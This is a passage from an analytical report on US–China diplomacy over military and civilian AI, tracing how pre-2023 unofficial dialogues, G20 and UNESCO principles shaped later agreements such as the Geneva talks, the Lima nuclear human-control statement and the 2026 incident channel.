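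In most of the crises when China would not talk, it was angry and blamed the United States, whereas in the two Milley calls it was frightened and wanted information. A false warning of an American attack would have resembled the Milley calls, so Chinese officers might well have used a channel. But if a software error had caused an American drone to hit a Chinese ship, Beijing would have been angry, and the record suggests that it would not have answered an American call.

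Milley's two calls to his Chinese counterpart show that reassurance could work without a channel devoted to AI, but they are weak evidence about an emergency that unfolds in minutes. Milley coordinated both calls with the defense secretary's staff before and after, according to Axios' *Milley says top Trump officials knew of calls to Chinese counterpart* (2021), and neither general was waiting to learn whether a missile would land.

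### Officials who knew their counterparts

Before they discussed the war scare, Milley and Li had talked in December 2019 and April 2020, according to CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021). Those earlier conversations may have made Milley's assurances easier to believe, though nobody can say by how much.

Officials who worked on military AI had no such contact through official talks. A Pentagon official who wanted to know whether a Chinese drone had malfunctioned could ask the PLA's foreign-relations office, but had no known counterpart responsible for AI safety. Regular talks would very probably have filled this gap, since officials can learn who does what on the other side just by attending meetings. This would have required much less openness than discussing test results.

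The benefit would have faded quickly, however. By 2022 Shanahan had retired and Gregory Allen had moved to a think tank, so the PLA would already have needed to get to know their successors. The unofficial dialogues also made up for part of the loss. Their participants could offer introductions and advice, but they couldn't account for a weapon's behavior in a crisis.

Later military talks have not clearly filled the gap. The crisis communications group met in Washington in November 2026. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) lists the lead officials as Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, from the PLA office that handles relations with the Americas and Oceania. Both were responsible for a region rather than a technology. According to Xinhua's *Chinese military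 confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), this was the fourth meeting. If this is the group that first met in October 2020, as seems likely, it has met only four times in six years, although the talks are described as annual.

### What the Pentagon still did not know

The best-documented loss is that Americans don't know how the PLA tests its AI. Gregory Allen described this gap in his CSIS article and thought the secrecy was dangerous in itself. American planners who can't tell whether a Chinese system is reliable may, for example, treat a malfunction as an attack.

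It's much less certain that an official channel would have supplied the information. The PLA could have sent officers with prepared statements, listened to the Americans and disclosed nothing. Talks might then have improved China's reputation without making its weapons safer. Gregory Allen gave an example of how easily China could improve its reputation. Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher at Oxford, had written in a book that China's public diplomacy on military AI was an encouraging sign, apparently without knowing about the PLA's refusals.

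Formal talks could have made this problem worse if American officials had taken a polite meeting as evidence of careful testing, though experienced officials probably would not have. Even evasive answers could have been informative. If the PLA had refused several times to say whether it investigated AI accidents, the Pentagon would at least have known which question to press. Participants in the nuclear dialogue took three to five years to speak candidly, so AI talks that began in 2019 might have produced little of substance by the end of 2022.

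Nobody seems to have made up for this loss. In November 2026 American officials expected new talks to include sharing methods for testing advanced AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing them could help both countries examine commercial models, but there is no sign that it would cover the PLA's weapons.

### Agreement on terms

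The lack of official definitions was a smaller loss, partly because the unofficial glossaries provided a starting point. The two governments and their companies also came to use similar language about civilian AI without negotiating it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) marked each passage about a risk or a way of governing AI in 44 policy and company documents from the two countries, most from 2023 or later, then judged how closely the two countries' views matched. They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy, and strong overlap on how much users should know about a system.

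The study left out international declarations, so this agreement did not come from diplomats negotiating a shared text. But similar documents don't prove that officials would apply the words the same way. The sample was also mostly about civilian systems, and military terms remained unclear. In 2026 Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", AsiaOne reported. He did not define "major" or say what the human would have to do, and the American and Chinese glossaries had already differed on the human's role.

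An earlier official channel could have let each military explain how it defined its terms. The two sides might still not have agreed on a shared definition, because some of the disagreement was about policy. But comparing definitions was probably the easiest task officials could have done before 2023, since it didn't require them to describe any weapons.

### The chance to set limits early

John Allen argued for acting early because a country has less incentive to give up a weapon once its army has deployed it. By then, commanders have written plans that depend on the weapon, soldiers have trained with it, and the government has spent money it can't get back. He contrasted AI with cybersecurity, where serious debate began only after countries had built a global network and learned to exploit it.

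The logic is sound, and this loss could have had the largest consequences of all. But the argument assumes that both governments were willing to accept limits while the weapons were immature. Their positions at the UN suggest they were not, since neither offered to give up a weapon it was likely to build. A bilateral channel might have helped them reach a narrower agreement, for example on nuclear launch decisions, though Chinese experts had been hesitant even about that.

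John Allen's own comparison with cybersecurity also gives some reason to think late agreements can work. In September 2015, long after both countries had built up their hacking forces, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage (Segal, *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*). The agreement left both governments free to spy on each other for ordinary reasons of state.

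Chinese hacking of companies fell. The American security firm FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions by China-based groups in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but found only 13 breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between late 2015 and mid-2016.

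The agreement can't fully explain the decline, which had already begun in mid-2014, according to CIO. FireEye's report *Red Line Drawn* also mentioned China's military and political reforms, public exposure of the hacking, and US government action. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, cited the 2014 US indictment of five PLA officers and the threat of sanctions just before the agreement, according to Fortune (2016). But Lawfare described a faster drop after the two presidents made their pledge, so the agreement probably reinforced a change that US pressure had helped to start.

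China seems to have kept much of the agreement for about two years and then less and less of it. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters. But he also said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behavior had worsened over the past year, C4ISRNET (2018) reported. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute had similarly judged that China was clearly or probably breaking its promises to the United States, Australia and Germany, according to Segal.

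A similar bargain on military AI would have been harder to keep. Companies could detect hackers in their networks, and firms such as FireEye could compare cases and publish the results. But no outside firm can watch a PLA exercise and tell whether an officer checked a target before a drone attacked it. The United States had also threatened sanctions over the hacking, but it seems to have applied no comparable pressure when it asked to discuss AI accidents.

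The 2026 understanding between Trump and Xi suggests that the two countries could still agree on limits, at least in a broadly worded promise. It's too early to tell whether either military will give up anything it has deployed. If neither does, that would fit John Allen's warning, but it would not show that the two militaries would have accepted the same limit in 2020.

### How large were the losses?

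The gaps in knowledge and contacts are documented, but how much of them an official channel would have filled is a guess. Claims that talks would have prevented a war or produced early limits on weapons are much more speculative, because they assume that the PLA would have agreed to talk, said something useful and acted on what it heard. The claim about preventing a war also assumes that a serious accident would have happened.

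The lack of an official channel probably did little harm from 2017 to 2022. Few AI-enabled weapons were in service, the two militaries could still reassure each other in a real scare, and a new channel would have had the same problem with unanswered calls as the existing ones. The delay may have mattered more later. Officers who began meeting in 2019 might have been ready to discuss test methods by about 2024, when AI systems were far more capable and governments took their risks more seriously. Even that head start is uncertain, because China would quite possibly have suspended the meetings in August 2022 along with its other military talks.

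## Which later agreements built on the work done before 2023?

From late 2023 the United States and China endorsed several statements on AI together, and their officials held their first talks dedicated to AI. ChatGPT had come out after the earlier principles and unofficial meetings, and it gave both governments a reason to discuss AI even if American and Chinese experts had never met. The order of events therefore doesn't show that the earlier work deserves all the credit.

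Under a stricter test, a later step builds on the earlier work only if it names an earlier text, repeats distinctive wording from one, involved some of the same people, or shares an idea so specific that two groups would be unlikely to think of it separately. A general wish for talks isn't specific enough.

This test will miss some influence, because officials can take an idea from an unofficial meeting without saying so. It can also overstate the influence of earlier work, since governments sometimes cite an old text out of habit and would have agreed without it.

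### The declarations of 2023

In September 2023 the G20's leaders, including Biden and China's Premier Li Qiang, met in New Delhi and reaffirmed their commitment to the "G20 AI Principles (2019)". This was the year's clearest citation of earlier work, though it attracted little notice. The leaders added very little to the principles, but they referred to them by name, so the reaffirmation easily passes the test.

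A more important agreement was the Bletchley Declaration of November 1, 2023, which twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to at a British summit on the safety of the most capable AI models. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening, as did Gina Raimondo, who had warned in 2021 against letting China write the rules for AI. The governments acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

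The declaration refers only to "existing international fora" and names neither the G20 principles nor UNESCO's Recommendation. Like both earlier texts, it lists transparency, explainability, fairness and accountability among the matters that governments need to address. But by 2023 almost every document on AI ethics had a similar list, so the overlap is weak evidence of borrowing. Neither earlier text covered the declaration's main concern, the dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

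The unofficial meeting most relevant to Bletchley was also too recent to count as earlier work. In October 2023, AI scientists including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua met at Ditchley Park in England and called for coordinated action on the risks of advanced AI.

Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the American account, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through government talks. The Chinese account also mentioned government talks on AI. Fu Ying and the NSCAI had recommended official talks years before. Many other people had also recommended them, including Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, who in October 2023 urged the two presidents to discuss AI at that meeting. Because the idea was so general and had so many possible sources, a link to the work done before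 2023 is no more than plausible.

Biden and Xi did not promise at Woodside in November 2023 to ban AI in nuclear weapons and drones, though Asia Financial, citing the South China Morning Post, had run a headline saying they would. The report suggests that somebody was already discussing a nuclear commitment a year before the two presidents made one in Lima.

### The Geneva talks

Officials held the promised talks in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to the White House readout, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator, and the office that runs the Communist Party's foreign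 affairs commission.

Neither the Pentagon nor the PLA is on that list, so the talks did not meet the Pentagon's two earlier requests.

The two governments described the tone of the discussion similarly but differed on what complaints had been raised. Washington called it "candid and constructive", and Beijing said the two sides had exchanged views "in-depth, professionally, and constructively" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). The Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, without giving examples. The Chinese said they had taken "a stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure", which presumably meant the chip controls and Biden's order limiting American investment in Chinese AI.

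The two sides also seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that China saw the talks as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, much like the earlier climate dialogues, while the United States wanted a specialized channel on AI safety and risk. That would explain why diplomats who handle North America led the Chinese side and technology officials led the American side.

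Ryan Hass was harsher on Brookings' podcast in July 2026, calling the Biden administration's one attempt at an AI dialogue "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He thought the delegations had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. Hass wasn't at the talks, and he helps run an unofficial dialogue that looks better by comparison. But the two readouts fit his description, and no second round followed.

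The American delegation had some ties to the earlier work. Center had worked for the NSCAI, which recommended official dialogues with China in 2021. Chhabra had been a fellow at Brookings, though there is no sign that he took part in its talks with Tsinghua. Given these careers, the delegation very probably knew of the earlier proposals, but that doesn't show that the proposals shaped the meeting, which departed from them in two respects. The NSCAI had wanted to keep talks about danger apart from disputes over technology, but officials raised both at the Geneva meeting. And if Hass is right, the officials had done too little of the kind of preparation that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams did with their memos.

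### The two UN resolutions

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both by consensus. The United States drafted the first, adopted on March 21, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China drafted the second, adopted on July 1, on helping developing countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, as did more than 100 other countries. Both resolutions exclude military AI.

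The American resolution mentions UNESCO's Recommendation among earlier international efforts. The link is documented but slight, because drafters of UN resolutions routinely list earlier UN work on a subject. The mention is also a little surprising, since the United States had rejoined UNESCO less than a year before.

In the Chinese resolution, the General Assembly calls for an open, fair and "non-discriminatory" business environment for AI. This builds on Xi's G20 speech of November 2020, in which he made nearly the same request. American officials probably took the wording as a complaint about export controls, but they co-sponsored the resolution anyway. They risked little by doing so because General Assembly resolutions are non-binding.

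Some experts also worked on both UNESCO's Recommendation and the UN's later AI efforts. Zeng Yi, who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, helped write the first version of the Recommendation. In October 2023 he joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, whose members also included Americans. The advisory body was separate from the negotiations on the two resolutions, so Zeng's membership shows continuity among experts but doesn't show that they influenced what the two governments agreed.

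China cared about the forum as well as the wording of the American resolution. Keaten and Chan note that Beijing wants the UN to lead global governance of AI, which could sideline the United States. Supporting the resolution therefore served a Chinese aim unrelated to building on earlier cooperation.

### Who influenced the Lima statement?

On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting. The two presidents also agreed that countries should develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way.

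The American account describes the AI part of the Lima meeting as building on the Geneva dialogue and the co-sponsored UN resolutions, which date from the same year as the meeting. Neither the G20 principles nor the Recommendation appears in the account.

People involved in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have suggested that it had some influence. At Brookings' event in January 2025, Colin Kahl said that the two teams had agreed on the aim of keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that "we're proud to say" the presidents had endorsed the principle. He did not say that one had caused the other. Chris Meserole saw "some evidence" for the dialogue's theory that norms would start between the two powers and then spread. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the talks, made the strongest claim, that progress on human control of nuclear weapons "came from the publication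 of a common glossary".

Forrest's version is the least likely because the teams published their glossaries in August 2024, four months after Brookings reported their understanding on nuclear weapons. The definitions may have helped people talk about human control, but the principle predates their publication.

It was also much older than the understanding. Several American texts had set it out before 2023, and later ones repeated it.

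| Source | Date | What has to stay in human hands |
|---|---|---|
| NSCAI | March 2021 | Authorizing the use of nuclear weapons |
| The United States, Britain and France | July 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on use |
| The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review | October 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision |
| Brookings–Tsinghua teams | Made public in April 2024 | The final decision to use nuclear weapons |
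| Biden and Xi | November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |

The NSCAI also recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize a nuclear launch, and then seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The American government did almost exactly this. It stated the policy in 2022, and around the beginning of May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to Asia Financial. China made such a statement six months later.

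Other governments were also promoting human control of nuclear decisions. In September 2024, about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul endorsed a plan for the responsible use of military AI that included it. China attended but did not endorse the plan.

The 2022 formula requires humans to keep control of every action critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as to making it, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. The 2022 wording would therefore cover an early-warning system that alerts leaders to an incoming missile. If China's leaders chose to retaliate after a false warning, as in Gregory Allen's scenario, humans would have made the decision, so nobody would have broken the promise made in Lima.

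In this respect, the Lima wording is closer to the NSCAI's version and the Brookings–Tsinghua understanding than to official American policy, which slightly supports the participants' claim. But negotiators could easily have reached the narrower wording on their own by cutting the American formula until China would accept it. China had not accepted the longer version in Seoul two months earlier.

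Kahl's career shows how hard it is to separate these sources. He was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy when it published the Nuclear Posture Review in October 2022, and he began to lead the American team in the unofficial dialogue after leaving the government. If he helped persuade Chinese experts to accept human control, he was bringing them a policy that the US government already had, and the idea may then have passed from the dialogue to the Chinese government.

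Why China agreed therefore remains an open question. Unofficial talks could well have helped. Chinese participants were hesitant about such a promise in early 2021 but had accepted the principle by April 2024. The dialogue's reports could have shown Beijing that China's own experts saw no harm in the promise.

But China also had good reasons to agree without experts' help. The promise required no changes, since there is no sign that China's leaders wanted to let a machine make launch decisions, and it involved no inspections. In July 2024 China had suspended talks on arms control and nonproliferation in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, so a short sentence on nuclear weapons was an easy way to look responsible. The agreement also gave Biden something to announce at his last meeting with Xi.

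The content of the Lima statement very likely came from American policy, and the unofficial talks quite possibly made it easier for China to accept. But there is perhaps only a one-in-five chance that Biden and Xi would have made no such statement in Lima without those talks.

Two days later, both presidents were at the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro. The leaders' declaration there drew far less attention than the Lima statement, but it has a stronger link to the earlier work because it reaffirmed "the G20 AI principles and the UNESCO Recommendation on Ethics of AI".

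### The two years without official AI talks

After Geneva, officials from the two countries held no AI talks for 28 months, until September 2026. Xiao, who had taken part in the unofficial dialogue from the start, found this "remarkable" given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents involving frontier systems.

The presidents made their Lima statement during this gap, which shows they could agree on a principle without a working channel between their experts. But they could do little to follow it up. Biden left office two months later, and nobody met to discuss what human control would involve.

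The change of president also ended, at least for a time, the US and Chinese habit of endorsing the same texts. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive AI, but the United States refused to. The declaration acknowledged UNESCO's Recommendation, the 2024 UN resolutions, and the work of the OECD and the G20, citing the earlier efforts more fully than almost any other text of these years.

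### The agreements of 2026

Official talks returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to The Standard, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to mention an AI dialogue, and China's foreign ministry confirmed it the following week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that the two presidents had agreed to "hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue".

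According to a Fudan University commentary citing Reuters, US and Chinese trade negotiators were now mainly coordinating AI issues, whereas diplomats and technology officials had run the 2024 talks. In the commentary's account, the trade teams took on this role because they already met often and had a fairly stable channel, and the dialogue would probably lean toward trade-related subjects such as export controls.

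Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who met in New York on September 20, had no known part in the UN group, the G20 principles or the unofficial dialogues, so it is much less likely that the people involved link their talks to that earlier work. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) says the two discussed a communication channel for AI concerns as part of their preparations for Xi's visit to Washington that week. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* says the officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

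Hass had recommended in July that the two governments agree on an agenda before the next talks. They seem to have done more of this preparation than in 2024, since economic officials had discussed the incident channel days before the presidents announced it.

At the end of Xi's visit, the US and Chinese governments published almost identical sentences on AI, which diplomats had presumably agreed on in advance. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side. Both governments said the dialogue would let them "exchange views on risks and benefits" and that they would set up a channel for incidents.

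One difference was the name. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, and China announced an "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, by the White House's account, the two leaders had agreed to use the American term. China evidently had not adopted it. The difference is small, but it shows that the White House could say Xi had agreed to more than Beijing would state publicly.

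The incident channel resembles the crisis mechanism that participants in the unofficial dialogue wanted and the incidents agreement that the NSCAI suggested, but both proposals were about military crises. Economic officials prepared the 2026 channel, and the published sentences do not define an incident or mention weapons. The accidents and misuse of frontier models that Xiao described are a more obvious reason for creating it. ChinaTechNews also reports that prominent people had been calling for tighter AI rules in the weeks before.

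Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has recently argued that rivals could misread a cyber incident caused or worsened by AI as deliberate escalation. An incident channel would be useful for this problem, which could connect the civilian and military versions of such a channel. But the argument seems to reflect the abilities of recent models, so it's better evidence of what unofficial experts contribute now than of what they contributed before 2023.

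ABC News reported that Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. AI incidents and military crises went to separate groups of officials, somewhat as the NSCAI had recommended in 2021. There is no sign that anyone was following its advice, and governments often divide work like this between the departments responsible for it.

By November 11, Bessent had said that the new dialogue had been launched, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Both governments had planned another round for that month, but it is unclear whether officials held one apart from the presidents' next meeting.

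### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, at the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne first quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. A little later, he limited this to launching a "major military operation". Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. Only the broader promise could forbid this.

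The Chinese account is different again. In Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout contains nothing about military decisions, and it presents these points as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the presidents. It uses the Chinese for "super intelligence" when it paraphrases Trump, who wanted more cooperation on AI, but Xi's remarks use the ordinary term for AI.

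| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same commitment |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI, or at least in major ones | Xi calls for AI to stay under human control, with no mention of the military |

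Bessent may still be right. He was the first to mention the AI dialogue in May, and Beijing confirmed it within days. China's own position papers also call for human control of weapons, so Xi would have had little reason to object. But Udinmwen (2026) reported on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing confirms it, the Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the Lima statement, although it covers a broader subject.

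It is also hard to trace to any one source. The UN group's 11 principles, which both countries accepted in 2019, included human responsibility for weapons, and the Lima statement applied a similar idea to nuclear weapons. Neither account of Shenzhen mentions the principles or the Lima statement. Xi's phrase about human control has an equally long history in China. An Gang's 2019 guess that "controllability" could win international agreement now looks good, but that doesn't show that anyone in Shenzhen had read him.

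The presidents agreed to write an action plan for what both governments call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could make the understanding on military AI more definite, but neither government has said it will cover AI.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent defended the restrictions in the interview where he announced the agreement. He also argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

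### From documented links to plausible ones

| Later step | Earlier work | What they share | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 leaders' declarations, 2023 and 2024 | G20 principles, and UNESCO's Recommendation in 2024 | The later texts name the earlier ones | Documented |
| American UN resolution, March 2024 | UNESCO's Recommendation | A mention among earlier efforts | Documented but slight |
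| Lima statement, 2024 | NSCAI's advice and American policy of 2022 | A specific idea, followed by a public request to China | Very likely |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | NSCAI's proposal for dialogues | A former staff member | The person is documented, the influence is not |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | The same principle, and reports to both governments | Plausible |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | G20 principles and UNESCO's Recommendation | Common vocabulary | Weak |
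| Incident channel, 2026 | NSCAI and the unofficial dialogues | A loosely similar idea | Merely plausible |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | The UN group's principles | Human responsibility for weapons | Merely plausible |
| Woodside summit, 2023 | Public calls for official talks | A general wish for talks | Merely plausible |

The best-documented links between the earlier work and later agreements are also the least consequential. Diplomats at the G20 and the UN look for language that every member has already accepted, so they routinely cite old texts. When the US and Chinese presidents meet alone, their officials write a few new sentences and have no reason to list their sources. As a result, the multilateral work looks more influential than it probably was, and the unofficial talks may have had some influence that went unrecorded. The unofficial talks can't have had much influence on the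 AI agreements of 2026, because trade officials with different concerns were running the negotiations by then.

Later agreements may stop even citing the work done before 2023. The United States boycotted the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, so the Rio declaration is the last G20 declaration that both the United States and China endorsed. The United States will host the next summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Washington was cutting back the G20's agenda and treating the summit largely as an occasion for the two presidents to meet. AsiaOne expects that meeting to deal with import duties and the tariff truce.
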